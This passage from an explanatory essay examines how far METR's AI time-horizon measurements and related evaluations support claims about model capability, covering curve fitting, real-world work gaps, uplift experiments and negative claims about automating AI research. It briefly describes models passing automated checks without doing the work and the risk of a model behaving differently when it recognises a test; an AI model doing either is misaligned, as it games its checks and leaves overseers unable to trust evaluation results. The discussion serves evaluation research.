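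The choice of curve also matters. When METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. In a separate note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) defends its simple curve as easy to understand and says there are too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

### Cheating and broken tasks

For step 4, METR has to rule out successes and failures that have little to do with the task. A model can pass an automated check without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, has several people review them, and rescores them where necessary. It also checks whether models ran out of tokens, and keeps some tasks private, which makes them less likely to leak into training data.

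Remaining faults would matter most at very high success rates. METR therefore does not publish a 99% horizon, although many customers would want one. It estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of results scored incorrectly. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails only three of 300 tasks, so three broken tasks would double its apparent failure rate.

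METR expects the 99% horizon to show a trend similar to those of the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if it does, nobody knows how long the 99% horizon is. A company that needs almost every result to be right cannot work out the 99% horizon from a 27-hour horizon at 50% success.

### Human time and difficulty

A single time horizon is a good summary only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is step 5 applied to time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time people take. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of that time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose.

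Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's graph do not always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian recommends interpreting horizons together with diagnostic plots that show where human time is a poor guide to difficulty.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results show. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for this reason. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, or odds of 9 to 1. If its odds are nine times higher on the easier half of one-hour tasks and nine times lower on the harder half, its chances are about 99% and 50%. Its average success rate is then 74%, because the harder tasks lower its chance by about 40 points and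 the easier ones raise it by only about 9.

But METR fits each model's curve to its results on both easy and hard tasks, so the curve should already include much of this effect. METR worries about an error in the other direction, because the curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks, which tends to make 80% horizons too short and 50% horizons too long. A simple check would be to count how often a model succeeds at tasks close to its estimated 80% horizon.

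### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The similar trends are convergent evidence for rapid progress, but the different horizons don't support a single horizon that applies to all work. METR expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

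METR's human times come from people who were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly for this reason and partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR scored it holistically instead of with automated checks.

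METR's November report added tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour figure does not measure their performance on those tasks.

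In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other organisations may have different standards, and a model that falls short of Epoch AI's can still be very useful. But the result is evidence against taking a top benchmark score to mean that a model can do the job.

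*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's current doubling time, a factor of 33 amounts to about 18 months of progress. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so it may not be just a delay.

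Naam obtained the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could score at most 80%. Still, METR's warnings about tidy tasks and low-context workers give reason to expect a large gap, and supporting step 7 would require evidence that closes it.

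Experiments with people can show more directly whether better models help with real work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better model went to better researchers. The pilot covers a single task with a measurable result, so it does not show that the same gain would appear in work that depends on judgement.

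This evidence gives fairly good support to METR's narrow claim that horizons on tidy software tasks are long and growing fast, although the exact values are uncertain. It does not support the claim that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace a professional for 27 hours of ordinary work.

### When the conclusion is that a model cannot do something

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. In a text contributed to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. People worry about this threshold because an AI that reached it might improve itself without human involvement.

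A claim that a model has *not* reached a threshold depends on the seven steps differently. At step 4, the main danger becomes errors that lower the score, such as broken tools, a small token budget or tests that reject correct work. Artefacts that inflate scores are less of a concern, because if a model has seen some of the answers and still fails, the case against the capability is stronger.

Repeated failure is also weak evidence by itself. A model that fails all 60 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 5%, because a model with that rate has a roughly 5% chance (0.95^60) of failing every time. Someone who can make 100 attempts would then almost certainly succeed at least once. If all 60 failures have one cause, such as a bad prompt, a better prompt could raise the success rate much further. The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 3 and 7, because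 the claim covers all the conditions under which people might use the model. Evaluators need strong elicitation and some assurance that the model was trying and did not behave differently because it recognised a test.

The negative claim is easier to support in one respect. If full automation of research requires designing good experiments, and a model cannot do that under any conditions, then it has not reached the threshold. This conclusion doesn't require showing that research ability is a single factor or that it exists inside the model. At step 6, the evaluator instead has to ask whether the dangerous capability requires the tasks the model failed. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful is evidence of this sort, though it came from a separate report.

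METR based its observations on API access to the model and information from Anthropic. It concluded with more confidence that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. That conclusion rested mainly on one task (Budget NanoGPT Speedrun), a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Strong performance on such tasks does not show whether the model can automate the rest of research.

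METR received no payment for the evaluation, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR evaluated one snapshot of the model, so later training could have changed the result. For its broader view, METR refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on much more internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that report's conclusions. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports each step of the reasoning.

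### Whether validation is too slow

Developers replace models within months, but a thorough validation study can take years. A time-horizon evaluation alone takes METR at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. METR did not publish a horizon for some notable models, such as GPT-5.5. When it released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it noted that the newest models already failed relatively few of them (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

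The problem gets worse as models improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models at the end of a year-long study would have horizons about ten times as long as those it started with. The evidence also takes more work to collect. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours would require 8,100 hours of skilled work, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

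However, evaluators can reuse much of this work because it is about the benchmark. Once they have timed people on a task and fixed its marking, they can give the task to every later model. Factor structure can change as new models appear, but rechecking it mostly requires scores that evaluators already have. Other checks, such as rewording prompts or removing answer options, take little more than computing time. AI can also speed up validation. ErnestScribbler used AI to write almost all of the code for a reanalysis of METR's results.

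The objection is stronger for claims about long-term results. Nobody can measure how a model performs over six months of real work before it is replaced. Evaluators can study older models and assume that the relation between score and performance also holds for newer ones, but a new model may get its score in a different way, as did the retrieving model that the company bought for its invoices.

A lack of time is a good reason to make a narrower claim. A developer with two days can report a score with error bars, describe the protocol, and leave the word "reasoning" out of the announcement. Bean and colleagues accept that some benchmarks won't meet every item on their checklist because of practical trade-offs, and ask authors to explain any item they skip.

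That solution works less well for dangerous capabilities. "The model failed these 60 tasks" may be accurate, but a regulator needs to know whether the model could cause harm after release. If the evaluator has no time to test stronger elicitation, the regulator does not yet know. In that case, the developer can delay the release or add safeguards as if the model had the capability.
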